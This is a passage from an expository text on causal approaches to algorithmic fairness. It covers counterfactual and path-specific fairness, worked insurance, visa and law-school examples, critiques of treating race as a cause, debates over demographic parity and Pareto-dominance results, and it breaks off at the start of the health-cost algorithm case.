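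Most of a graph's assumptions are in the arrows its author leaves out. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, point out that an arrow only allows for an effect, which may be zero, whereas a missing arrow rules the effect out. The insurer's graph has no arrow from race to accidents, and much of what follows depends on that omission.

### The definition and its three steps

Write S(g) for the score that the tool would give a person if their group were set to g. The score is counterfactually fair if

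P(S(A) = s ∣ X = x, G = g) = P(S(B) = s ∣ X = x, G = g)

for every score s, every set of facts x and either actual group g. The part after the bar holds what the analyst knows about the real person. It is the same on both sides, because both sides concern the same person. The definition uses probabilities because the facts may not be enough to work out the background variables exactly.

The calculation has three steps, which the causal literature calls abduction, action and prediction:

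1. Infer the person's background variables from the recorded facts. A driver in group B has a car with a redness of 5, so U = 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Change the group. Replace G = 1 with G = 0 and keep U at 3.
3. Recompute everything downstream of the group. The car's redness becomes 0 + 3 = 3. The cost of accidents stays at $300, because nothing in its equation has changed.

The insurer then runs its tool on the real and counterfactual drivers and compares their scores. The table shows this comparison for the two formulas that ordinary least-squares regression would produce, one from redness alone and one from redness and race. The last column shows a cruder test, which changes the driver's group but leaves redness the same.

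| | Real driver (G = 1, X = 5) | Counterfactual driver (G = 0, X = 3) | Group column flipped (G = 0, X = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redness only: 100 + 50X | $350 | $250 | $350 |
| Redness and race: 100X − 200G | $300 | $300 | $500 |

The first formula satisfies unawareness because it ignores race, but it is not counterfactually fair. It charges this driver $350 for accidents that cost $300, and would have charged $250 if the driver had belonged to group A. The second formula uses race to subtract the part of the redness that race explains, leaving 100U. It is counterfactually fair and also more accurate.

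Flipping the group column gives the wrong answer for both formulas. The first passes the test because it doesn't use that column, so its output can't change, and the second fails. A driver in group A with a redness of 5 has an aggressiveness of 5, not 3, so the flipped record describes a different and more dangerous driver. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) makes the same point with a 27-year-old man who has an income of 65,000 and a 60% chance of getting a loan. Changing his recorded gender leaves his income and marital history unchanged, although gender can influence both.

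Adding the group to the inputs does not always produce a fair score. Suppose garages overcharge drivers in group B, which raises the cost of their accidents by $40, so that Y = 100U + 40G. A regression on redness and race now gives 100X − 160G, which is $340 for the real driver and $300 for the counterfactual one. To pass the test, the insurer has to calculate U and predict the cost from U alone. The best such formula is 20 + 100U, which gives $320 in both worlds. Drivers in group B then pay $20 less than their accidents cost, and drivers in group A pay $20 more.

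Russell and colleagues prove that a score is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that are not downstream of the group. Inferred background variables meet this condition, so the insurer may use U. When the recorded facts don't determine U exactly, their algorithm draws many plausible values for each person, trains the tool on all of them, and averages the predictions.

The supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* shows that if the background variables can be calculated exactly from the group and the other facts, a score built from them satisfies demographic parity. When base rates differ, such a score cannot also satisfy sufficiency. Under the insurer's last formula, for example, drivers with a score of $320 cost $340 in one group and $300 in the other. Russell and colleagues reply that if group membership affects the recorded outcome, that outcome is the wrong target, and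 a tool should aim at the part that group membership does not cause. On that view, the conflict between group criteria is irrelevant. But the theorems still hold for the recorded outcome, so this argument will only satisfy people who agree that the outcome should be replaced.

### The visa example

The main example in Kusner and Loftus's comment is a dataset about who gets a visa to work in a country. Their graph has four variables:

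- Country of origin affects religion and whether the person gets a visa.
- Religion affects whether the person gets a visa.
- Type of work affects whether the person gets a visa.

An algorithm trained on these past decisions, with religion among its inputs, would probably learn to favour some religions. Kusner and Loftus suggest asking whether the algorithm would have granted a particular applicant a visa had that applicant been Christian. In their graph, changing the applicant's religion changes only the past visa decision, so type of work stays the same. An algorithm that uses only type of work is therefore counterfactually fair, because it gives the same answer for every religion.

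Kusner and Loftus's passing algorithm also leaves out country of origin. The formal definition doesn't require this if religion is the only protected attribute, because country is a cause of religion, and making an applicant Christian doesn't change where they were born. If 95% of a country's people share a religion, an algorithm could refuse everyone from that country and still pass. Russell and colleagues anticipate this problem and attribute it to the choice of protected attributes. They argue that if an attribute is protected, its causes normally should be too, so protecting race also means protecting the mother's race. By the same reasoning, protecting religion means protecting country of origin, and the algorithm may then use neither.

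The result also depends on the graph having no arrow into type of work. If employers in some countries keep members of a religious minority out of engineering, religion affects type of work, and an algorithm that favours engineers fails the test. The same goes for country of origin, which surely affects what work people do. Kusner and Loftus's graph is a teaching example, and a realistic version would leave the algorithm with much less information to use.

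A dataset alone usually cannot show which graph is right. Kusner and Loftus note that data from the visa graph could look identical to data from a graph in which religion has no effect on visas. They recommend experiments where possible, such as sending health-care professionals two online patient profiles that are identical except for names associated with different ethnic groups. Such experiments test only one aspect of ethnicity, so they can underestimate discrimination. The modeller still needs knowledge from the social sciences.

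### The law-school study

Russell and colleagues tested their method on a survey by the Law School Admission Council, which covers 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. It records each student's race, sex, score on the law-school entrance exam (LSAT), grade-point average (GPA) before law school, and first-year average in law school. The task was to predict the first-year average without letting race or sex affect the prediction.

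The paper describes three levels of assumptions, from weak to strong. At Level 1, the developer uses only recorded facts that race and sex do not affect. Russell and colleagues believed that race and sex affect both LSAT scores and GPA, so they had no inputs to use at Level 1.

At Level 2, the developer assumes that an unobserved variable, here the student's knowledge, affects the recorded data. Knowledge, race and sex all affect marks and the first-year grade, but the developer assumes that knowledge has the same distribution in every group. A program infers a range of plausible values for each student's knowledge, and a model called Fair K predicts the grade from those values.

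At Level 3, the developer assumes that each mark is the sum of a constant, an effect of race, an effect of sex and a remainder. The remainder is how far the student's mark is above or below the prediction for someone of that race and sex. A score of 36 in a group that averages 30 counts the same as 42 in a group that averages 36. A model called Fair Add predicts the grade from these remainders.

The researchers trained the models on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest. They compared the fair models with one that used every variable and one that left out race and sex. The error is the root mean squared error, for which lower is better.

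| Model | Inputs | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Remainders of LSAT and GPA | 0.918 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Compared with the full model, counterfactual fairness raised the error by 5% or 6% and unawareness by about 2%. Fair Add predicted better than Fair K because its stronger assumptions let it extract more information from the same marks.

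The researchers also checked whether the two ordinary models were counterfactually fair. They simulated students from the Level 2 model, changed each student's race or sex, recomputed the marks and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser degree, the unaware model's. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had only a weak effect on the marks in the fitted model. This check assumes the Level 2 model is true, so it shows how unfair the ordinary models are if knowledge has the same distribution in every group. *Counterfactual Fairness* defends the procedure as the usual way to test causal methods. The accuracy figures, by contrast, come from real students' grades.

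The supplement includes a second example, which uses data on 38,609 stops of men by the New York police in 2014. Officers arrested 12.1% of the white men they stopped and 19.8% of the Black Hispanic men. The researchers modelled arrests as the result of race and a single unobserved factor they called criminality, then used the model to estimate which of these men the police would have arrested if all of them had been white. They offered the model only as an illustration and did not claim that it had a solid theoretical basis.

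Newer methods make the law-school predictions more accurate under similar assumptions. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) infers a hidden ability variable, as in Level 2, and divides its range into intervals. It then adjusts an existing model's predictions so that Black and white students of similar inferred ability get similar predictions. Its error was 1.054, against 1.086 for Fair K in the same test. A rival method had an error of 1.052, but its remaining unfairness was 0.088, about ten times the new method's 0.009. These errors can't be compared with those in the table because the set-up differs from the 2017 one. The fairness guarantee still depends on the causal model, and bias can persist if the inferred ability partly reflects race.

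### Blocking only some pathways

Counterfactual fairness forbids group membership from affecting the score by any route, which is sometimes stricter than people want. The usual example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted about 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants in autumn 1973. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but more of the women applied to the most selective departments. If gender influences the choice of department, a counterfactually fair admissions model could not use that choice without correcting for gender's influence on it.

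Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, regard the effect of gender through department choice as fair. The supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* also treats it as fair, provided that the applicant controls the choice. Plečko and Bareinboim's version of the example instead attributes women's reluctance to apply to science departments to "various societal pressures", which makes the effect seem less fair. People have to judge whether such a path is fair, because a causal graph can show only that it exists.

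Plečko and Bareinboim construct a simple model that reproduces the 14-percentage-point gap in one version of the data. Science departments admit 80% of applicants and arts departments 10%, whatever the applicant's gender. 70% of men apply to science, so 59% of men get in, while 50% of women apply to science, so 45% get in. The whole gap comes from the choice of department. A university where men and women chose departments in the same proportions, but every department favoured men by 14 points, would have the same gap and so violate demographic parity to the same degree.

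More detailed records would separate them, but more detail does not help in every case. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) construct two causal models that produce identical data on the group, the inputs, the outcome and the best possible prediction. In one, the group affects the prediction only through a variable that the analyst accepts as legitimate. In the other, the group also has an effect that bypasses this variable. No criterion calculated from the data can distinguish the two models, and every group criterion in use is calculated this way.

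#### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues offer two ways to decide which causal routes from the group to the score are acceptable. The sceptical one treats every route as discrimination unless it passes through a resolving variable, which is a variable, such as department choice, whose influence is judged acceptable. This is a causal counterpart of demographic parity when there are no resolving variables, and of equalized odds when the true outcome is the only one.

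A more lenient analyst accepts every route except those through named proxies, such as a person's name. The requirement is then that changing the proxy must not change the distribution of scores:

P(S ∣ do(proxy = p)) = P(S ∣ do(proxy = p′)),

where "do" means that somebody sets the proxy's value, as in an experiment. This has a practical advantage, since nobody can assign people a different race, but an experimenter can easily put a different name on an application.

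Suppose recruiters rate applicants, and a foreign-sounding name lowers the rating by three points. The tool should keep the name as an input and add three points to the rating of every applicant who has such a name, so that a 62 becomes a 65. Deleting the name from the inputs would leave the penalty in the rating. The correction doesn't remove any effect of ethnicity on the rating through schooling, because the lenient analyst has not named schooling as a proxy.

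The three-point correction must equal the causal effect of the name on the rating. If the developer compares the average ratings of applicants with and without foreign-sounding names, the difference will also include the effect of schooling, and the correction will be too large or too small.

#### Correcting a person's record along the unfair routes

Chiappa and Gillam's definition keeps the individual counterfactual but changes the group only along the unfair routes. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out that if every route counts as unfair, this is the same as counterfactual fairness. An invented example shows how the method works. A company trains a tool on past promotions, with G = 1 for women, and finds

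rating = 50 − 4G + individual part

sales = 20 − 2G + 0.5 × rating + individual part

promotion score = rating + 2 × sales − 3G.

Suppose the company accepts the 2G in sales, which reflects shorter working hours, but considers the managers' ratings biased and the direct penalty in the last line unfair. The direct penalty lowers each woman's score by 3 points, and her lower rating lowers it by 4. The lower rating also reduces her sales by 2, perhaps because managers give better clients to highly rated staff, and this lowers her score by another 4 points. The tool therefore adds 11 points to every woman's score. It does not add back the 4 points lost to shorter hours, and a woman with unusually good sales still gets full credit for them.

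An earlier method by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser limits the unfair effect while fitting the model, then averages over the affected variables, here the rating and the sales. Chiappa and Gillam object that averaging throws away what the company knows about the particular woman. They also criticise Kilbertus and colleagues for discarding a whole variable when only part of it is unfair. Their method uses neural networks to handle more complicated equations, but it still requires the graph and a decision about whether each route is fair.

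#### Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

Drawing every arrow is a lot of work, so Plečko and Bareinboim propose a template, the standard fairness model, in which the analyst only sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators (which the attribute may affect), and confounders (which are associated with the attribute but not caused by it). The analyst doesn't need to know how the variables within a group affect each other, but has to assume that no hidden common causes link the groups.

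For COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and sex as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators. In their example, non-white defendants are 9 percentage points more likely than white defendants to be classed as high-risk. An analyst can use this model to split the gap into a direct effect of race, an indirect effect through the criminal record, and a spurious part due to differences in age and sex between the groups.

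*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) applies such a split to Adult, a standard income dataset. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect accounted for about 16 of those points. "Direct" means only that the effect does not pass through a recorded mediator, so it can include effects that pass through variables the dataset doesn't record.

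The split can also reveal a pattern that the raw gap hides. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes a study of deaths in intensive care that compared Indigenous with non-Indigenous patients in Australia and Black with white patients in the United States. The mortality gaps ran in opposite directions in the two countries, but the causal analysis found consistent mechanisms behind both. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same three-part split to the output of language models.

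The choice of which effects to permit also changes how closely a tool meets the older criteria. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) removes the forbidden effects from the data and then measures how far the resulting predictions depart from demographic parity and predictive parity. Forbidding every effect gave the smallest violation of demographic parity and the largest of predictive parity. Permitting the indirect and spurious effects should bring a tool closer to predictive parity. The choice between the two criteria then becomes a series of smaller questions that people can debate one at a time, such as whether a court may count prior offences.

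These definitions are easiest to apply when the protected attribute has only a few values. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a continuous attribute, such as age, allows infinitely many comparisons. A tool might treat a 30-year-old and a 31-year-old alike but treat a 60-year-old very differently.

### When the graph is unknown

Developers often cannot draw the whole causal graph with confidence. Causal discovery algorithms estimate it from data by checking which variables are still related when others are held fixed. They usually return a set of graphs that fit equally well, because the data may not show which of two correlated variables affects the other. Most methods from 2025 and 2026 work with this set instead of a single graph.

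*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) starts with the causal graphs that the data allow and uses expert knowledge to discard the implausible ones. For each remaining graph, it draws many values of the chosen fairness measure that are consistent with the data, and reports a range instead of a single figure. If the range for the direct effect of race on a loan decision ran from 2 to 9 percentage points, an auditor could conclude that race had some direct effect, whichever remaining graph was right. A range from −3 to 8 would leave the question open because it includes zero.

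The discovery step can produce different causal graphs from slightly different data. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério and colleagues (2026) address this by repeating the step on many random resamples of the records. They collect the sets of graphs compatible with what experts know, test the tool for counterfactual fairness under them, and report a confidence interval for the result. Russell and colleagues had earlier trained a tool to be approximately fair under several causal models at once, but people had to write those models by hand. Valério and colleagues' method assesses bias but doesn't remove it. It also assumes that there are no hidden variables, which the law-school study's Level 2 model includes by design. Kusner and Loftus's second test, sensitivity, addresses hidden variables.

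*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) requires less causal knowledge. Its method groups the variables into clusters and learns only how the clusters affect each other, which is more reliable than recovering every arrow in the causal graph. It also aims for a weaker guarantee, interventional fairness, under which changing everybody's group would leave the distribution of predictions the same. *Counterfactual Fairness* had warned that a tool can meet criteria of this kind while treating half the people much worse, and the other half much better, than it would if they were in the other group.

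## Objections to causal definitions of fairness

A test for counterfactual fairness compares each person with an unobservable version of that person who belongs to another group. Some critics object that data cannot establish what that version would be like, and some argue that the comparison makes no sense for race. Others argue that the definition adds little to demographic parity, or that following it leads to bad decisions.

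### Data that fit more than one causal model

Kusner and Loftus concede that a dataset alone generally can't identify the right causal model, because many models could have produced it. Take an invented college with two groups of applicants and one test. In group A, half score 40 and half score 30. In group B, half score 30 and half score 20. Everyone agrees on the graph, which has a single arrow from group to score. They can still disagree about what a member of group B would have scored in group A:

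| Actual score in group B | Score in group A if the effect is constant | Score in group A if the effect reverses the order |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 20 | 30 | 40 |

In the constant version, belonging to group B lowers every applicant's score by 10 points. In the reversed version, it lowers some applicants' scores by 20 points and leaves others unchanged. Both versions produce the same records. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random could not show which version is correct, because it would show each applicant's score in only one group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) makes the same point with equations. *Counterfactual Fairness* acknowledged in 2017 that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable.

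Kusner and Loftus's answer is a sensitivity test, which checks how much a conclusion depends on unmeasured factors. In their example of a criminal trial, the causal graph contains the defendant's race, the evidence, the quality of the defendant's lawyer and the verdict, plus two unobserved variables, structural racism and racism in the jury. A researcher who wants to know how much a good lawyer helps can repeat the estimate under different assumed levels of jury racism.

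Suppose juries convict 70% of Black defendants who have a poor lawyer and 50% of those who have a good one, in otherwise similar cases. If every jury listens to the lawyer, a good lawyer lowers the chance of conviction by 20 points. If a fifth of juries convict Black defendants whatever the lawyer does, a good lawyer must lower the chance by 25 points before the other juries to produce the same overall difference. If half of juries convict regardless, the figure is 40 points. That is the worst case, because good lawyers win half of these trials, so no more than half of juries can be convicting regardless. Kusner and Loftus suggest using worst-case simulations to change how courts select juries.

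#### What unmeasured causes do to a fair model

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, built a test of this kind for counterfactual fairness. They returned to the law-school data and assumed that race affects both GPA and LSAT scores, and that GPA affects LSAT scores. A fair model then uses only the remainder of each mark, the part that these causes do not explain. The usual method assumes that the two remainders are unrelated, but something unmeasured, such as private tutoring, could raise both. The test has three steps:

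1. Build the fair model on the assumption that the remainders are unrelated.
2. Assume instead that they have a certain correlation, refit the causal model, and calculate the marks each student would have had as a member of another race.
3. Run the fair model on the real and the counterfactual marks, and average the squared difference between the two predictions.

The difference is zero if the original assumption is right. In the law-school data, it rose quickly as the assumed correlation moved away from zero, then slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the early jump comes from a small error in the form of the model, not from confounding. They found a similar pattern when they used a 2014 survey of British health-service staff to predict health from three measures of satisfaction at work.

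On both datasets, ordinary models scored as less fair than the causal model at every correlation tested, whether or not they used race. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured an ordinary model's unfairness by how far its predictions were from those of the causal model, whose own assumptions were in doubt. Kusner and Loftus cite the study when they warn that bad causal models can make discrimination worse, but its experiments show only that a wrong model loses some of its fairness.

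#### Several graphs at once

When experts disagree about the causal graph, a developer could try to satisfy all of them. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a university that predicts which students will graduate on time. Experts might agree that race affects whether a student needs a paid job, but disagree about whether it affects study hours in any other way. A strict meritocrat might refuse to adjust study hours for race at all.

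Requiring exact fairness under every candidate model tends to leave only tools that give everybody the same prediction. In the invented college, the constant version requires the same prediction for a 30 in group B as for a 40 in group A, and for a 20 in group B as for a 30 in group A. The reversed version requires the same prediction for a 30 in either group. To satisfy both versions, a tool must give all four kinds of applicant the same prediction.

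Russell and colleagues therefore allow a person's real and counterfactual predictions to differ by a small amount, ε. Their method minimises

prediction error + λ × total excess over ε under all the candidate models

and uses the smallest λ that keeps the differences within ε. If a model gives only probabilities for the counterfactual, the limit has to hold with a chosen probability. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, pointed out that somebody still has to supply the candidate models.

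Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, objects to merging rival causal graphs because they can express different worldviews, with no single true one. Álvarez simulated two credit officers who assessed the same German loan applicants using graphs that differed by one arrow. The gap in approval rates between the two groups was 59 percentage points for one officer and 17 for the other, and the officers disagreed on 21.7% of the loans. The simulation shows how much one arrow can matter, but not that both graphs were equally well supported. Whether gender affects applicants' finances is partly a factual question, so a bank should look for evidence before it treats its officers' graphs as competing worldviews.

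#### People missing from the data

A causal model can also be wrong because of how people were selected into the data. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, consider law-school applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Those who apply with good marks anyway are probably exceptional. A model fitted only to applicants can fail to account for this and treat them like average applicants without the disability.

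Silva replies that a counterfactually fair model can recognise such applicants. Suppose two applicants both score 36, and one has the disability. That applicant would have scored at least 36 without it, and the other would have scored at most 36 with it. A model that gives credit for both the real and the counterfactual score therefore never ranks the disabled applicant lower. But this argument depends on the assumption that the disability lowers scores, and the two applicants could still tie. How much extra credit the disabled applicant deserves depends partly on people who never applied and so aren't in the data.

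### Whether race can be a cause

Statisticians have long doubted that race can be a cause, on the principle of "no causation without manipulation". A researcher can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but can't assign a person a different race.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes an objection that would hold even if such a change were possible. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats white people, changing a few outward signs but remaining the same man. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this view of race is mistaken. On the constructivist view, which most academics and judges say they accept, slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law produced racial categories. If so, the schooling and work history that a causal graph shows as effects of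 race are partly constitutive of being Black in America. An analyst who changes the race and keeps everything else fixed is then no longer comparing one person under two conditions.

The objection also applies to audit studies, in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names. The best-known one used names such as Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal. Lily Hu asks in *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) why nobody runs the study with Katie and Claire. If discrimination were only an irrational response to a surface trait, she argues, a preference for Claires over Katies would be at least as interesting. Researchers choose Greg and Jamal because those names stand for groups with a particular history. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that finding a causal effect is not enough to identify discrimination, which also requires an account of what the racial categories mean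 and a moral theory of how people in them should be treated.

#### Perceived race

The usual reply, which James Greiner and Donald Rubin put forward in 2011, is to study the effect of perceived race. A researcher can change the name on an application and observe what the employer does, without imagining a different life for the applicant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference research. Its supporters commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, the legal term for treating someone differently because of race, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question whether they are the same.

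Kohler-Hausmann gives one reason for doubt in an earlier article: signs of race change how people interpret everything else about a person. An employer might read the same gap in a CV as travel for Greg and as unemployment for Jamal. But the experiment has still found that the employer responds differently to the same document, which is worth knowing.

Perceived race can also be hard to establish. Kohler-Hausmann describes a 2015 case in which the Justice Department accused a North Carolina sheriff of discriminating against Latinos. The department's expert had sent observers to count how many traffic violators looked Hispanic. The judge excluded the study because the observers had no stated standard for deciding who looked Hispanic, and the department lost.

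The main weakness of this reply for algorithms is that it covers only the moment of decision. A model that predicts law-school grades from earlier marks doesn't use race as an input, but discrimination may have lowered those marks years before.

#### Particular pathways

Other researchers, such as Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, treat race as a bundle of components, some of which can change, rather than as a single variable. Silva similarly argues that some aspects of race may be causes even if it is difficult to intervene on all of them at once. Path-specific methods adjust only the causal paths that people consider unfair. This approach answers the objection about manipulation, but not Kohler-Hausmann's.

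In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), Hu accepts that path-specific methods take more account of how race shapes a life, then asks which counterfactual they should use. Jamal has a GPA of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart could be any of these:

- Greg, with a 3.7 at the same school
- Greg, with a 3.9 at the same school, after an adjustment for the racial gap in grades there
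- Greg, with a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby, after an adjustment for the national gap

The school's gap and the national gap are both real, and no causal fact shows which one is fair to use. Hu concludes that people first judge which outcomes are unjust, then draw the causal graph to match, and change it if it gives a result they reject.

Hu's conclusion goes too far, because causal facts can change moral judgments. Many people think differently about Berkeley's admissions once they learn that women were more likely than men to apply to the most selective departments. But the problem with Greg's grades is real, and a developer who adjusts for past discrimination has to choose a comparison that the causal graph does not specify.

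### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity, the simpler criterion it was meant to improve on. They first show that a counterfactually fair tool gives every group the same distribution of predictions. Such a tool relies only on background variables, such as ability, that are independent of group membership. If ability has the same distribution in every group, so do predictions based on ability alone.

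Silva accepts this for the simplest causal graphs, but it fails when a tool may also use a cause of the protected attribute, such as country of origin in the visa example. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that the Berkeley case is simple enough for the result to hold if there are no unmeasured common causes. Under that condition, the university would fail counterfactual fairness because of its overall gap, even if every department treated men and women alike.

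The dispute is mainly about the converse. Rosenblatt and Witter claim that a trivial change turns any tool with demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. Suppose the invented college adds 10 points to every score in group B. Half of each group then has 40 and half has 30, so predictions based on the adjusted scores satisfy demographic parity. If the college then calls the adjusted score "ability" and declares that group membership does not affect it, changing an applicant's group under that causal model leaves the prediction the same.

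Silva objects that naming a number "ability" does not make it a real cause. If the constant version is true, the college's tool is counterfactually fair. An applicant from group B with a 30 gets an adjusted score of 40, and would also have had a 40 in group A. If the reversed version is true, the same applicant would have had only a 30 in group A, so the tool is not counterfactually fair. It satisfies demographic parity in both cases. Silva proves the point more generally for bell-shaped score distributions, where counterfactual fairness depends on the correlation between the scores the same person would have in each group. That correlation cannot be determined from any data.

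Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a tool with demographic parity can fail the test if somebody else specifies the causal model, but their claim is about developers who can choose the model themselves. Silva is right about the definition, since a test is worthless if developers can pick whichever model their tool passes. But Rosenblatt and Witter have a point about practice, because the law-school study's Fair Add model assumes constant effects, and under that assumption the causal correction does little more than remove differences between group averages. Silva replies that the 2017 paper used such models only as illustrations.

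Rosenblatt and Witter also tested three methods from *Counterfactual Fairness* against simple alternatives, on the law-school data and two other datasets. One alternative rescales outcomes so every group has the same average and spread. Two of the simple methods were fairer, faster and more accurate than all three causal ones. They also kept people in the same order within their group, which the causal methods often did not. Silva disputes the comparison. The first causal method should use only facts that race does not affect, but Rosenblatt and Witter replaced it with unawareness because such facts hardly ever exist.

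### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues look instead at the results of following causal definitions. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, they simulate 100,000 applicants to a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score. Applicants in one group, the target group, have had fewer educational opportunities, which lowers their average preparation and scores. The college can admit a fixed share of applicants, and each stakeholder values an admission at

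chance of graduating + λ if the applicant belongs to the target group.

A stakeholder who cares only about graduation has λ = 0, and one who also values diversity has a higher λ. At λ = 0.25, an applicant from the target group with a 50% chance of graduating is worth as much as an applicant from outside it with a 75% chance. Stakeholders can disagree about λ, but within each group they all prefer the applicants most likely to graduate, so the best policy for any of them sets one threshold for each group on the chance of graduating.

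Nilforoshan and colleagues calculated the best policy that each causal criterion permits. In every case, the college could have had both more graduates and more students from the target group by dropping the criterion. Every stakeholder in the example would therefore reject the fair policy, whatever their λ. Such a policy is called strongly Pareto dominated.

They then proved that this happens for almost every possible population. The proof covers counterfactual equalized odds, which requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. Once the college picks a threshold for one race, matching the rates among applicants who would graduate determines the threshold for the other. The rates among the remaining applicants then match only by coincidence. The proof also covers counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness.

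#### Why the fair policy can be a lottery

In the simulation, the only policy that counterfactual fairness permitted was to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of race or test score. The reason can be seen in the small invented college. Suppose that group membership affects scores unpredictably, so that anyone in one group might have had either score in the other. Suppose also that the kind of applicant most likely to be admitted has a 60% chance. Counterfactual fairness requires that these applicants would also have had an average chance of 60% in the other group. Since nobody's chance is above 60%, everyone in the other group must have a chance of exactly 60%. By the same argument, starting from that group, everyone in the first group must have a 60% chance too.

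If the college also knew each applicant's age, which race doesn't affect, it could select people by age but still not by test score.

The lottery result depends on the effect of race varying between people. If the effect is constant, the college can set a threshold of 40 for group A and 30 for group B. This policy is counterfactually fair and admits the best applicants from each group. Nilforoshan and colleagues think constant effects would be rare, because race probably affects test scores in complicated ways. Developers can therefore avoid the lottery by assuming a constant effect, but that assumption is hard to believe.

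#### How far the result reaches

The theorem assumes that stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants of the same race. In the admissions example, all stakeholders rank applicants by their chance of graduating. Someone who wants to reward effort, or to compensate people for past discrimination, may rank them differently. The theorem also holds only for "almost every" population, so there are exceptions. One weaker criterion, counterfactual predictive parity, requires that rejected applicants would have graduated at the same rate in every group if admitted. It can be compatible with an efficient policy in general, though not in the admissions example. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem is not limited to causal definitions.

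Silva's 2024 note distinguishes predictions from decisions. A college could make counterfactually fair predictions of first-year grades, then add other goals when it makes offers, such as a minimum intake from poorer backgrounds. This helps if the predictions are informative. But the lottery argument also applies to predictions calculated only from race and test score, so in the simulated college every applicant would get the same fair prediction.

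Silva also questions using the outcome as it stands. An applicant's chance of graduating, or of repaying a business loan, may be low because of prejudice that will continue after the decision. Silva calls it fatalism to refuse people for this reason, but admits that accepting them may not do them a favour if they then fail and bear the burden. Silva's proposed remedy, which is not part of the definition of counterfactual fairness, is to share that burden through public or charitable funds, tax incentives for lenders, or easier transfers between university courses.

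Nilforoshan and colleagues still rely on causal reasoning. They recommend choosing policies by their expected consequences, which requires estimating what admission would do for each applicant. The college then includes its preferences for diversity in the goal itself and has to state how much weight it gives them.

### The choice moves into the graph

Causal definitions don't resolve the conflict between the group criteria, because a counterfactually fair tool that satisfies demographic parity still can't satisfy sufficiency when base rates differ. Permitting some causal routes from group membership to the prediction changes which group criterion a tool comes closest to meeting, but someone has to decide which routes to permit. Two analysts with the same data can disagree about that decision, about which variables cause which, and about how group membership affects individuals.

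People can also disagree about which attributes to protect. *Counterfactual Fairness* suggested that anyone who protects an attribute should normally protect its causes too, and some researchers, including Fawkes and colleagues, read this as a requirement. Silva, a coauthor, now takes responsibility for the confusing wording and says the definition never required this. The choice of protected attributes is a value judgment that people must make before applying the definition.

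Moving the choice into the graph makes it easier to debate but makes the verdict harder to check. An outsider with the right records can test a group criterion, whereas a counterfactual verdict also depends on assumptions that nobody can test. Kusner and Loftus themselves see a warning sign when an attribute such as ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information in the graph, and say that an algorithm would then only cover up a system that needs fundamental change. In the law-school study, race influenced both of the marks available to the model.

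## Errors in the outcome data, and what decisions change later

An outsider can check a group criterion without a causal model, but the check depends on accurate outcome records. Equalized odds compares error rates among people with the same recorded outcome, and calibration compares scores with those recorded outcomes. If the records are wrong more often for one group than for another, a tool can pass either test and still fail it when measured against the true outcomes.

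### The health-cost algorithm

The best-documented case is the medical algorithm that Kusner and Loftus describe at the start of their comment. American health systems use such tools to pick patients for care programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, cite industry estimates that these tools score about 200 million people a year. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see one commercial tool's inputs, scores and target, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

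The tool uses a patient's insurance claims from the past year, but not race, to predict the cost of their care over the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme. It also asked primary care doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

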